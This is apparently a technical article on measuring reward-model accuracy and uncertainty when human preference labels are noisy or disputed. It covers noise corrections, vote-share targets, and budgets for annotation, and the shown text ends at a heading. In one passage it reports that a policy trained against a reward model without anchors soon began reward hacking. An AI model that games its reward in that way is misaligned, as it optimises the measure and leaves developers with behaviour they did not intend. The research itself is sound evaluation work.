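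Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes can greatly increase standard errors even when the judge is fairly accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are right, even if it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and a judge agrees with the model's choice on 98% of the pairs it got right and 60% of those it got wrong. The judge is right on 86% of pairs, slightly more than the annotators in the running example. But b − a, the difference between the two agreement rates, is only 0.38, so the correction multiplies standard errors by 2.6. Judging more pairs also can't remove the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates.

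Reusing one set of error rates for several models is also risky. A judge biased towards the style of one reward model's preferred answers will wrongly accept them more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes such differences as the main danger of a shared correction, and warns that corrected estimates can also be unstable when there are few trusted labels.

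### When the noise varies from pair to pair

The correction fails in the earlier example where annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, because their 73% agreement rate still implies a flip rate of 0.161. Suppose a reward model predicts every vote share exactly, with a p near 1 on the unanimous pairs and 0.5 on the rest. On the unanimous pairs the observed frequency is 1.0, and the correction turns it into

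(1.0 − 0.161) / 0.678 = 1.24

A frequency cannot exceed 1, so the assumption of constant noise must be wrong. The correction raises the model's ECE from zero to 0.11. If the 54% are matters of taste, they have no true answer for a correction to recover.

The problem doesn't show in the model's overall accuracy, where the correction raises the measured 0.73 to a plausible 0.84. It may not show in a bin either. If half the pairs in a bin are unanimous and half are coin flips, the observed frequency of 0.75 becomes 0.87. Ordinary reward models could easily produce such bins, since Zhang and colleagues found that they were about equally confident on disputed and agreed pairs. A value slightly above 1 may also be due to chance, especially in a small bin. An impossible value in a large bin is good evidence against the correction, but finding none is only weak evidence that the correction is right.

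Less extreme variation also biases the result. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that what matters is whether the noise rate varies together with the model's accuracy. Written for preference pairs, its result is

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e − 2 × covariance

where a is the true accuracy, e is the average flip rate, and the covariance is between the flip rate on a pair and the model's chance of being right about it. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 0.05 and a model accuracy of 95%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 0.272 and a model accuracy of 65%. The averages are again 0.161 and 0.80, but the measured accuracy is 0.737 instead of 0.703, and the correction gives 0.85. When people and the reward model struggle with the same pairs, corrected accuracy comes out too high.

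Correcting the easy and hard pairs separately gives the right answers, 0.95 and 0.65. For calibration, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that researchers need only the average noise in each bin, which is much easier to estimate than the noise on each example. With two votes per pair, they could calculate each bin's agreement rate. In the coin-flip example, annotators always agree in the top bin, so its flip rate is 0 and the observed frequency stays at 1.0. In the other bin they agree half the time, which implies a flip rate of 0.5, so the correction divides by zero. It should be undefined there, because coin flips contain no information about which answer is better.

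AUROC is harder to correct than accuracy. In the earlier example of a score that was high on disputed pairs and uninformative about genuine errors, the average flip rate was 0.25. Correcting with that rate gives the right accuracy, 0.85, but raises the score's AUROC from 0.70 to 1.19, when its true value is 0.50. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves bounds on the ranking error when noise varies from case to case, under conditions that keep the noisy probabilities in the same order as the true ones. The earlier example breaks those conditions because a correct prediction is more likely to be counted as an error on a disputed pair than on a clear one.

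### When annotators share mistakes

Correlated errors among annotators do not matter if the error rates are known, because the correction uses each annotator's average separately, but they matter a great deal when researchers estimate the rates from the votes. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) examines such estimates for three medical tests and concludes that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

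Suppose three annotators each have a flip rate of 0.161, but the first two learned from the same misleading guide and agree on 80% of pairs instead of the 73% expected if their errors were independent. The three-annotator formula gives the first two a flip rate of 0.11 and the third 0.20, so it makes the annotators who share mistakes seem more reliable than they are and the independent one seem less reliable. Using this formula to estimate the error rates of AI judges would be especially risky, because the errors of Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were strongly correlated.

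Mistakes that all annotators share can't be detected from their votes. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a misconception makes the worse answer look better to everyone, and that annotators otherwise err independently 16.1% of the time. Two annotators still agree on 73% of pairs, and every method based on their votes still gives a flip rate of 0.161, but the true rate is 0.229. If the reward model has learned the same misconception and is wrong on another 10% of pairs, its true accuracy is 0.80, but its corrected accuracy is 0.90.

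The correction can also magnify a shared bias. In the earlier example, an AI judge repeated a reward model's 100 mistakes about length, which raised one uncertainty score's AUROC from its true value of 0.65 to 0.91. Applying the AUROC formula with the correct values of c and d raises the estimate further, to 0.96.

Experts who don't share the misconception could expose it, but correcting for it would take more than a single flip rate. Using the true rate of 0.229 gives the reward model an accuracy of 1.00, when the correct figure is 0.80. Researchers have to estimate two rates separately, because the annotators wrongly accept the model's choice on half the pairs it gets wrong and wrongly reject it on only 16% of those it gets right. With both rates, the formula returns 0.80. But 200 expert-checked pairs would include only about 40 of the reward model's mistakes, and the corrected accuracy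 would have a standard error of more than 0.08. Scoring the model directly against the experts on the same pairs would give a standard error of 0.028.

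## Using the distribution of votes as the target

All of these corrections assume that each pair has a true answer, but matters of taste don't have one. Researchers can instead use the vote share q as the target for the reward model's predictions. Each prediction is then judged by its distance from q instead of as right or wrong, and a good uncertainty score should be high where that distance is large.

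### Three measures of distance

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer the first answer in a pair. The table compares four predictions. Excess log loss is the expected log loss on one random vote, minus the 0.611 that a perfect prediction would get.

| Predicted probability (p) | Absolute distance | Squared distance | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
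| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.778 |

Absolute distance is the easiest to interpret, since 0.20 means that the prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Squared distance gives large errors more weight, so a 20-point error counts four times as much as a 10-point error. If the vote share is 0.70, both measures give predictions of 0.50 and 0.90 the same score. Log loss, measured above its minimum, penalises 0.90 almost twice as heavily as 0.50, because it gives more weight to errors that leave a sizeable minority with too little probability.

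### Correcting for a small number of votes

Researchers see only a few votes on each pair, not q itself. With four votes, the observed share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. If q is 0.70, a reward model that predicts exactly 0.70 still differs from the observed share by 0.185 on average, with a mean squared error of 0.0525.

Absolute distance can also favour the wrong prediction. A p of 0.75 has an average absolute distance of only 0.170 from the four-vote share, so it beats the correct p of 0.70. Squared distance doesn't have this problem, because the noise adds the same amount to every model's score:

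expected (p − x)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

Here x is the observed share among n independent votes. With one vote, the formula gives the expected Brier score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out the bias in the squared distance it uses to train reward models on observed vote shares.

To remove the bias, researchers have to estimate q(1 − q)/n and subtract it. Putting x in place of q gives an estimate that is too low, since a handful of votes tends to look more one-sided than the population. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for this exactly:

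corrected squared distance = (p − x)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1)

If three of four annotators pick the first answer and p is 0.70, the corrected squared distance is 0.0025 − 0.0625 = −0.06. A real squared distance can't be negative, so this value means little for that pair alone. But if p is exactly right, the corrected distance averages to the true value, zero, over all the ways the four votes could fall. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring the bias back.

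Absolute distance and excess log loss have no exact correction of this kind. With n votes, the expected value of any statistic is a polynomial in q of degree at most n. Squared distance has degree two, but the other two measures aren't polynomials in q, so estimating them well takes many votes per pair.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

With two votes, y1 and y2, each equal to 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, the corrected squared distance simplifies to

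(p − y1)(p − y2)

The votes are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, (p − q)². Suppose p is 0.90 and q is 0.70. Both annotators pick the first answer 49% of the time, which gives a product of 0.01. They split 42% of the time, for a product of −0.09, and both reject the first answer 9% of the time, for a product of 0.81. The average is 0.0049 − 0.0378 + 0.0729 = 0.04, which equals (0.90 − 0.70)².

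The same two votes also show how much people disagree. They differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the rate at which they differ estimates q(1 − q), the variance of a single vote. Researchers can therefore test a reward model's two kinds of uncertainty separately. Epistemic uncertainty should track (p − q)², the squared error of the model's prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty should track q(1 − q).

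Consider two reward models, A and B, each an ensemble of two members. On 1,000 pairs, the members of model A give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80, so the model predicts 0.70 and reports an epistemic uncertainty of 0.01 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.20. Model B does the same on another 1,000 pairs. The pairs differ in how people vote:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vote shares | 0.70 on every pair | 0.50 on half, 0.90 on half |
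| Average vote for the first answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both annotators prefer the first answer | 49% | 53% |
| Annotators split | 42% | 34% |
| Both annotators reject the first answer | 9% | 13% |
| Average of (p − y1)(p − y2) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Half the rate of disagreement | 0.21 | 0.17 |

With one vote per pair, the two models look identical. A second vote per pair shows that model A predicts the vote shares accurately, while model B fails to distinguish evenly split pairs from lopsided ones. Model B's ensemble spread understates its epistemic uncertainty by a factor of four, and its aleatoric score attributes some of the model's own uncertainty to disagreement among annotators.

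On 1,000 pairs, the average product has a standard error of about 0.007. That is small enough to detect model B's 0.04, but not to tell whether model A's true value is 0 or the reported 0.01. Researchers can also group the test pairs by epistemic uncertainty and compare each group's average product with its average reported uncertainty. A large average product can also come from ordinary miscalibration. If a model predicted 0.90 for pairs that all had a vote share of 0.70, the average would again be 0.04, but ECE against single votes would also detect that problem.

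This test avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a score that flagged disputed pairs beat one that flagged genuine errors. Suppose the disputed pairs reflect taste, and the reward model gives a p of 0.50 on them and 0.85 on the clear pairs. Its squared distance from the vote share is then zero on the disputed pairs, 0.02 on the clear pairs it gets right and 0.72 on the clear pairs it gets wrong, so the score that flags genuine errors does better. If the model had also given 0.85 on the disputed pairs, it would have been wrong about the votes there, and its epistemic uncertainty should have been high.

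Research on language models suggests that tests without disagreement can hide this kind of failure. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that current uncertainty estimators perform well on unambiguous questions but close to randomly on ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports two opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, correct answers get higher uncertainty scores, which overlap with those of wrong answers. When a question is underspecified, the model picks one reading and its uncertainty is too low.

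The two votes must be sampled independently from the population. Suppose each pair goes to two annotators from the same country, and 50% of annotators in one country and 90% in another prefer the first answer. A p of 0.70 is exactly right for the two countries combined, but the product averages 0.04, as if the model were 20 points off. Keeping only the annotators who agreed most, as HelpSteer2 did, also makes reward models' errors look larger than they are.

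### Learning from pairs of labels

A reward model can also learn to estimate its own ignorance from pairs of votes. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare the idea to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. The student gains nothing by it if they already know the subject. The researchers train a model to predict two people's labels for the same item, and let it see the first label while predicting the second. If the model already knows the vote share, the first label shouldn't change its prediction. The more the prediction changes, the less the model knew:

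epistemic variance = P(y1 = 1) × [P(y2 = 1 given y1 = 1) − P(y1 = 1)]

Trained this way, model A would learn that after one vote for the first answer, the chance of another is still 0.70, so its epistemic variance would be zero. Model B would learn that the chance rises to 0.757, because a vote for the first answer makes it more likely that the pair's votes are lopsided. Its epistemic variance would be 0.70 × 0.057 = 0.04, which equals its actual squared distance from the vote shares.

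Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a model's predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, the variance it reports equals the average squared distance between p and q over the items it treats alike. This guarantee applies to the group's average, not to any single item. It also gives an interval, because for any share β, at most that share of the items have a distance between p and q of √(variance/β) or more. These intervals are wide. With β at 5%, a variance of 0.04 gives 0.70 plus or minus 0.89, which covers every possible value from 0 to 1. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.10 would require a variance of 0.0005.

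Since real models are never perfectly calibrated, the researchers also give a way to correct the reported variances. On held-out items with two labels each, they divide (p − y1)(p − y2) by the variance the model reported. They then calculate an upper confidence limit for the average ratio and multiply every reported variance by it. If model B reported a variance of 0.01, its ratio would be about 4 and its intervals would double in width. The correction works for any yes-or-no label and needs no assumptions about the vote shares, provided the held-out items resemble those the model will be used on. It can require a lot of data, and the paper's illustration uses a million examples.

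The experiments used CIFAR-10H, which has many labels per photograph, so the researchers could compare each reported variance with the actual distance from the vote shares. They also made a harder version with extra labels and scrambled pixels in the middle of each photograph. The table gives the variances summed over all labels.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared distance | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
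|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all label variance as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Single network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's result matters most for reward models, because ensembles are the most common way to estimate their uncertainty. On the ordinary photographs, the ensemble's spread was about a quarter of the real squared distance. On the harder version, the real distance nearly tripled but the spread did not change. All eight networks missed the same things, so they agreed with one another while being wrong about the votes. Nobody has shown that reward-model ensembles are off by a similar factor, but testing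 this takes only two independent votes per pair, and MultiPref has four.

### Higher-order calibration

Two votes are enough to estimate the average squared distance but not to recover the full range of vote shares. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider models that predict a whole distribution of vote shares. Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Doctors may be evenly split on the scan, or the model may be unable to tell clear cases that need a cast from clear cases that don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels are an even mix either way. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if they are evenly split on each scan and never if every scan is clear.

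A model is higher-order calibrated if the real vote shares of all items that get the same prediction follow the predicted distribution. In the earlier example, model B would have to predict that half the pairs have a vote share of 0.50 and half 0.90. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that such a model's aleatoric uncertainty equals the real average disagreement over those items, and that its epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of the items' vote distributions from their mean. As in Johnson and colleagues' work, the guarantee applies to groups of items.

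With k votes per item, researchers can check an approximate version of this property, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. How many votes they need depends on how they measure disagreement. If the measure is 4q(1 − q), two are enough, because its average depends only on the averages of q and q², and q² is the probability that both votes favour the first answer. Shannon entropy, the measure behind log loss, requires more than two votes. On CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty based on Shannon entropy kept improving well beyond two labels per image.

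They achieve this calibration by sorting items into bins and recording how often each combination of votes occurs in each bin. Under the worst-case theory, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the estimate of 4q(1 − q) is within 0.1 takes about 65,000 preference pairs per bin. Ordinary sampling theory suggests that far fewer are needed, since 1,000 pairs with two votes each give a standard error of about 0.03.

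Ahdritz and colleagues also show that a model can have perfect aleatoric scores and still predict the wrong labels. A vote share of 0.30 for an answer reflects as much disagreement as a share of 0.70, so a reward model that always favoured the less popular answer could pass a test of its aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers should therefore also check how far the model's predictions are from the vote shares.

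### Models that predict how people disagree

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to report both kinds of uncertainty. Its model predicts a mean and a variance for each of several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, and the paper treats the total variance as aleatoric uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues train three such models and use the largest gap between the three models' rewards as epistemic uncertainty. One of their two training methods samples a score from the predicted normal distribution and penalises its squared error. This adds the variance to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is zero. They used the other method, maximum likelihood, for the uncertainty tests.

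Lou and colleagues tested both scores on arithmetic problems, chosen as an example of unfamiliar material, and both were higher there than on ordinary prompts. An epistemic score should be higher on unfamiliar material, but a true aleatoric score should have been lower, because people have little reason to disagree about arithmetic. The predicted variance apparently included epistemic uncertainty as well. The training data may partly explain this, because HelpSteer2 published only combined ratings at the time, so the model was not trained on disagreements between individual annotators. Accuracy rose when the researchers discarded uncertain predictions, but that does not show which kind of uncertainty the scores measured.

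#### *Judging with Confidence*

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train AI judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population would prefer one answer to the other. They fine-tuned two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same number of votes used in two ways:

- 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, from which the judge learned to write out the observed vote share;
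- 50,000 pairs with one vote each, on which reinforcement learning rewarded the judge according to a proper scoring rule, either the Brier score or log loss.

The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a randomly chosen persona for each vote. The seven personas included a safety advocate, a "concision champion" and an everyday user, who was four times as likely to be chosen as any of the others. The test used 1,000 more pairs, each with ten such votes.

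| Method | Gemma, squared distance | Gemma, agreement with majority | Qwen, squared distance | Qwen, agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.182 | 67.2% |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuned, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
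| Brier reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |
| Log-loss reward, one vote per pair | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.119 | 82.4% |

Training with the Brier reward brought both judges closest to the vote shares. Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the baselines on every measure, but their table shows that for Gemma, simple temperature scaling came closer to the vote shares than two of the three trained versions and had the lowest ECE. However, the researchers computed ECE against majority labels, which favour judges that are too confident about the vote share.

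These squared distances include noise because each share comes from only ten votes. Since q(1 − q) is at most 0.25, the noise adds at most 0.025 to each distance. The best Gemma judge's true squared distance is therefore between 0.051 and 0.076, or a typical error of 23 to 28 points. The noise is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect the differences between them.

Training on more pairs with one vote each worked better than training on fewer pairs with ten. The two groups also used different training methods, which could have explained the result, so the researchers trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. It still did worse than with 50,000 pairs with one vote each, so the variety of the pairs seems to have mattered.

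A judge can also be checked without votes by swapping the two answers. The probabilities it gives for the two orders should add up to 1. For the best Gemma judge, the sum was off by 0.10 on average, so its predictions must have been off by at least 5 percentage points on average, whatever the vote shares were. For the untrained Gemma judge's stated confidences, the sum was off by 0.22.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its voters are personas of one language model. The judges did well on 1,000 pairs labelled by three people each, where Gemma with the Brier reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But this only tests whether the judges picked the winner, not whether they predicted the vote share accurately. Li and colleagues also say their judges' uncertainty is aleatoric. A p of 0.50 may mean that the judge expects an even split or that it has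 no idea how people would vote, and its output doesn't distinguish the two.

#### Ensembles that represent people

Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble in which each reward model represents a coherent point of view. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score that answer higher. They call this pairwise calibration and measure it by the squared distance between the two shares. They prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in inverse proportion to the squared distance allowed, so a small ensemble can be enough.

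Disagreement within such an ensemble represents disagreement among people, whereas in an ordinary ensemble, like those in *RewardUQ*, it is supposed to represent what the model has not learned. A developer who confused the two might pay for more votes on pairs where the ensemble had already learned to predict that people disagree.

The ensembles had a lower squared distance from the vote shares than the best possible single reward function, but the comparison treats a single function as putting all its weight on one answer. On a pair with a vote share of 0.70, that function's squared distance is at least 0.09. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted 0.70 for the same pair would have a squared distance of zero, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting vote shares requires an ensemble.

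#### Using anchors to recover the variance

Mean-and-variance models, like that of Zhang and colleagues, give each answer an average reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is then

p = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that preference pairs alone cannot determine r and s. If two answers' means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, p is 0.76. Doubling all of these numbers gives the same p, so no amount of voting on pairs could show which version is right. Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing.

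Applying the same factor to every answer would do little harm, because the answers would keep their order from least to most divisive. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the factor could differ between prompts, which would make comparisons of s between prompts meaningless. Zhang and colleagues' model limits this problem by using fixed cut-offs between kinds of vote, which set a common scale.

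The anchor method sets the scale by rating each answer separately as good, normal or bad. The boundaries between these ratings are two fixed thresholds, τ1 and τ2, called anchors. If a bell curve describes opinion about the answer, the probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine both unknowns:

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1

Here z1 and z2 are the two probabilities converted to standard deviations. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer passes the lower one with probability 0.84 and the upper one with probability 0.16, z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, so r is 0 and s is 1. If a second answer's probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, r is still 0 but s is 2. The average opinion is the same for both answers, but people are more divided about the second.

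The proof assumes that the ratings come from the same spread of opinion as the votes. In the experiments on real data, another reward model or an AI judge gave each answer a single score, and two thresholds converted that score into a rating. A single fixed score contains no disagreement between people. Scores vary among answers that the model being trained barely distinguishes, and that variation is closer to the model's epistemic uncertainty. The anchors determine a value of s, but it need not be the spread of human opinion.

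The paper trained models on four datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. With Llama 3.2 3B as the starting model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, training on MultiPref with anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%, compared with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same soft labels, but accuracy on PPE-P fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. With HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 61.4% on PPE-P. The anchors also bring in the judge's knowledge of what makes a good answer, which could explain the higher accuracy even if the estimate of s is no better. Both benchmarks use hard labels, so they don't test whether s matches human disagreement.

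The estimated variance was still useful in practice. The researchers did better at picking the best of several answers when they ranked them by a low quantile of the predicted bell curve, which penalises a large s. In reinforcement learning, the models with anchors kept improving the language model, while the bell-curve model without anchors soon led to reward hacking. The researchers judged both results with another reward model, not people.

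### Objections to vote shares as a target

As the wing example showed, vote shares depend on who votes. Suppose 80% of a company's annotators come from group A and 20% from group B. In group A, 80% prefer the first answer, and in group B, 30% prefer it, so the overall vote share is 0.70. If the two groups are equally common among the product's users, the relevant vote share is 0.55, and a reward model that perfectly predicts the annotators' vote share is off by 15 percentage points.

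Researchers can fix this example by weighting the votes. Each vote from the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each vote from the second gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Multiplying (p − y1)(p − y2) by the two annotators' weights makes its expected value the squared distance between p and the users' vote share. Weighting adds noise, because a pair of votes from the smaller group counts 6.25 times. Researchers can also weight only by traits they recorded. Halpern and colleagues note that such traits explain only part of the variation, and people who match on all of them can still disagree sharply. Scores against majority labels depend just as much on the choice of annotators.

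A second objection is that a vote share can encode a shared mistake. The reward model that matched lay readers' votes on the wing example favours the false explanation, yet its squared distance is zero, so its epistemic uncertainty should be zero too. A developer who took that low uncertainty as evidence that the model was right about aerodynamics would be misled.

Defenders of vote shares can correctly reply that the score is meant to measure only how well a reward model predicts people's votes. But this means that when a question has a checkable answer, the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts which answer is correct.

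Vote shares also reflect both careless errors and real differences in preference. In the constant-noise example, careless errors alone lower the vote share to 0.839, so a reward model that correctly gives a p of 1 appears to be off by 16 percentage points. To match the votes, its aleatoric score would have to include those errors.

Repeat judgements by the same annotators can measure how much each contributes. Li and colleagues give each annotator their own probability of preferring an answer, which is 0 or 1 for someone with a firm preference. Call it h. The disagreement among votes then has two parts:

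q(1 − q) = average of h(1 − h) + variance of h

The first part is people's inconsistency with themselves, estimated as half the rate at which they change their answer when asked again. The second part is lasting differences between people. If slips are the only cause of disagreement, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, which happens on 27% of pairs in the example. If instead 70% of people always choose the first answer and 30% always choose the second, two people picked at random disagree 42% of the time, but nobody changes their answer.

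Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers, which suggests that inconsistency is common. But participants who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, and a changed answer may reflect a weak preference instead of a slip.

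## Choosing test labels: more pairs, more votes or checkable answers

Second votes, repeat judgements and expert checks all cost money that could otherwise buy votes on new pairs. A developer who can afford 4,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 4,000 pairs, two on each of 2,000 or four on each of 1,000. The best choice depends on what the test has to measure.

### Dividing 4,000 votes

The table compares the three designs. The ranking row assumes two reward models that have true accuracies of 80% and 78% and make mistakes independently. That row and the flip-rate row both use the usual annotator flip rate of 0.161. In the other two rows, a reward model gives a p of 0.70 on every pair, while the vote share is 0.50 on half the pairs and 0.90 on the rest.

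| What the test measures | 4,000 pairs, one vote | 2,000 pairs, two votes | 1,000 pairs, four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking the better reward model first | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| Standard error of the observed frequency in a bin with 400 votes | 2.3 points | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Standard error of the flip rate | – | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error of the average squared distance from the vote share | – | 0.005 | 0.004 |

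One vote per pair is best for ranking reward models and slightly better than the other two designs for measuring calibration. The designs differ in calibration precision only because vote shares vary among pairs within the bin.

Flip rates and squared distances need at least two votes on the same pair. Four votes make these estimates a little more precise and can also show whether noise is constant across pairs, which two or three votes cannot. If noise is constant, four annotators split evenly on 11% of pairs. If they always agree on 46% of pairs and vote at random on the rest, they split evenly on 20%. That difference is easy to see with 1,000 pairs, but 1,000 pairs cover fewer kinds of prompt than a larger set with fewer votes per pair, so the test may miss some of the reward model's weak spots.

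None of these designs can test epistemic uncertainty on individual pairs. If p is 0.90 and the vote share is 0.70, the squared distance is 0.04. Estimating it for one pair with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 87 votes, so the whole budget would cover 46 pairs. Disagreement on individual items is also hard to measure with few votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* compared the spread of a few votes with the spread of all 100 votes on the same item. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. With two or four votes per pair, researchers can only test whether groups of pairs with high reported uncertainty have large errors on average.

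The developer can avoid most of the trade-off with a mixed design, such as buying one vote on each of 3,000 random pairs and two votes on each of another 500. The chance of ranking the two reward models correctly is still 92%. From the 500 pairs, the developer can estimate the flip rate with a standard error of 1.5 points and the average squared distance with a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to detect a true value of 0.04.

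### Why one vote per pair is best for ranking

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves the ranking result in general. It considers how to spend a fixed budget of labels when comparing two binary classifiers, and names reward modelling as a leading example of such a task. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier.

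Label mistakes shrink the better classifier's expected lead. A majority vote of three restores some of that lead, but never increases it by more than a factor of 1.5. Spending the same votes on three times as many items reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger gain. The full proof covers only large budgets, but the researchers also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget by computer, and one label per item was always best.

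The theorem assumes that annotators are right more than half the time on every item. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of the whole annotator population, so a popular misconception about wings would count as right. The theorem also assumes that label mistakes don't favour the worse classifier, and that variation in difficulty doesn't make majority voting much less reliable on the items that only the worse classifier gets right.

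Reward models could violate the condition about label mistakes. Suppose only the better model is right on 12% of pairs, and only the worse model is right on another 10%. The worse model has learned the annotators' bias toward long answers, so the labels are right on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. With one vote per pair, the worse model has an expected lead of 3.2 points, and adding pairs makes the wrong ranking more certain. With five votes per pair, it still leads by 1.7 points. With fifteen, the better model leads by 0.8 points.

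Dorner and Hardt give two other exceptions. Several labels per item can be worthwhile when the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking, or when new items are expensive. Language models generate answers cheaply, but realistic prompts in a field such as law may be expensive.

Their theorem is about accuracy, but a similar calculation favours single votes for comparing uncertainty scores. In the earlier example, with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75, single votes on 4,000 pairs shrink the gap to 0.026, and each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.010. Majorities of three leave a gap of 0.038, but the same number of votes covers only 1,333 pairs, which raises the sampling error to 0.017. Single votes have this advantage only if label mistakes are random. When mistakes fall on disputed pairs, a score that merely flags disputes can get the higher AUROC, and collecting more single votes won't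 correct that.

### When many votes per item work better

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the same trade-off and found that the best design depends on the score. They fitted their simulator to datasets in which many people had rated each item, and used it to compare two simulated models. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's followed a mixture of 70% that distribution and 30% noise. They then looked for the fewest human ratings needed to show a statistically significant advantage for model A.

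| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority: total ratings (per item) | Distance between distributions: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

Measuring accuracy took one or two ratings per item, in line with Dorner and Hardt, except on a dataset with twelve possible labels, where it took 100 per item. For measuring the distance between distributions, about 100 ratings on each of six to eight items worked best.

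A reward-model test should not copy that second design. Its distance measure adds up absolute differences, which a small number of votes distorts, whereas researchers can correct squared distance with only two votes. The simulated models also gave a sample of answers to each item, so their distributions were noisy when there were few answers, but a reward model outputs its p directly. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not cover models with such soft predictions. Eight pairs also cannot represent the range of prompts a reward model receives.

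*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the study as showing that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. That advice is for measuring the range of opinion, and the article recommends more items for measuring agreement with the majority. In practice, the best choice can also lie between the two. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowdworkers to check explanations of a network's individual neurons, found that two raters per input gave the lowest expected error at most budgets. One rater was enough when the calculation started from another model's estimate.

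These calculations all treat votes on different items as independent, but the same person usually labels many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking who gave each rating. On the toxic comments, which the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

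Using only a few annotators can therefore waste a large labeling budget. Suppose ten people label 400 pairs each, and their rates of agreement with the reward model vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of people alone gives measured accuracy a standard error of 1.6 points, more than twice the 0.7 points from sampling 4,000 pairs. Reducing the 1.6 points requires more annotators, because collecting more pairs from the same ten people leaves it unchanged.

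### Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on

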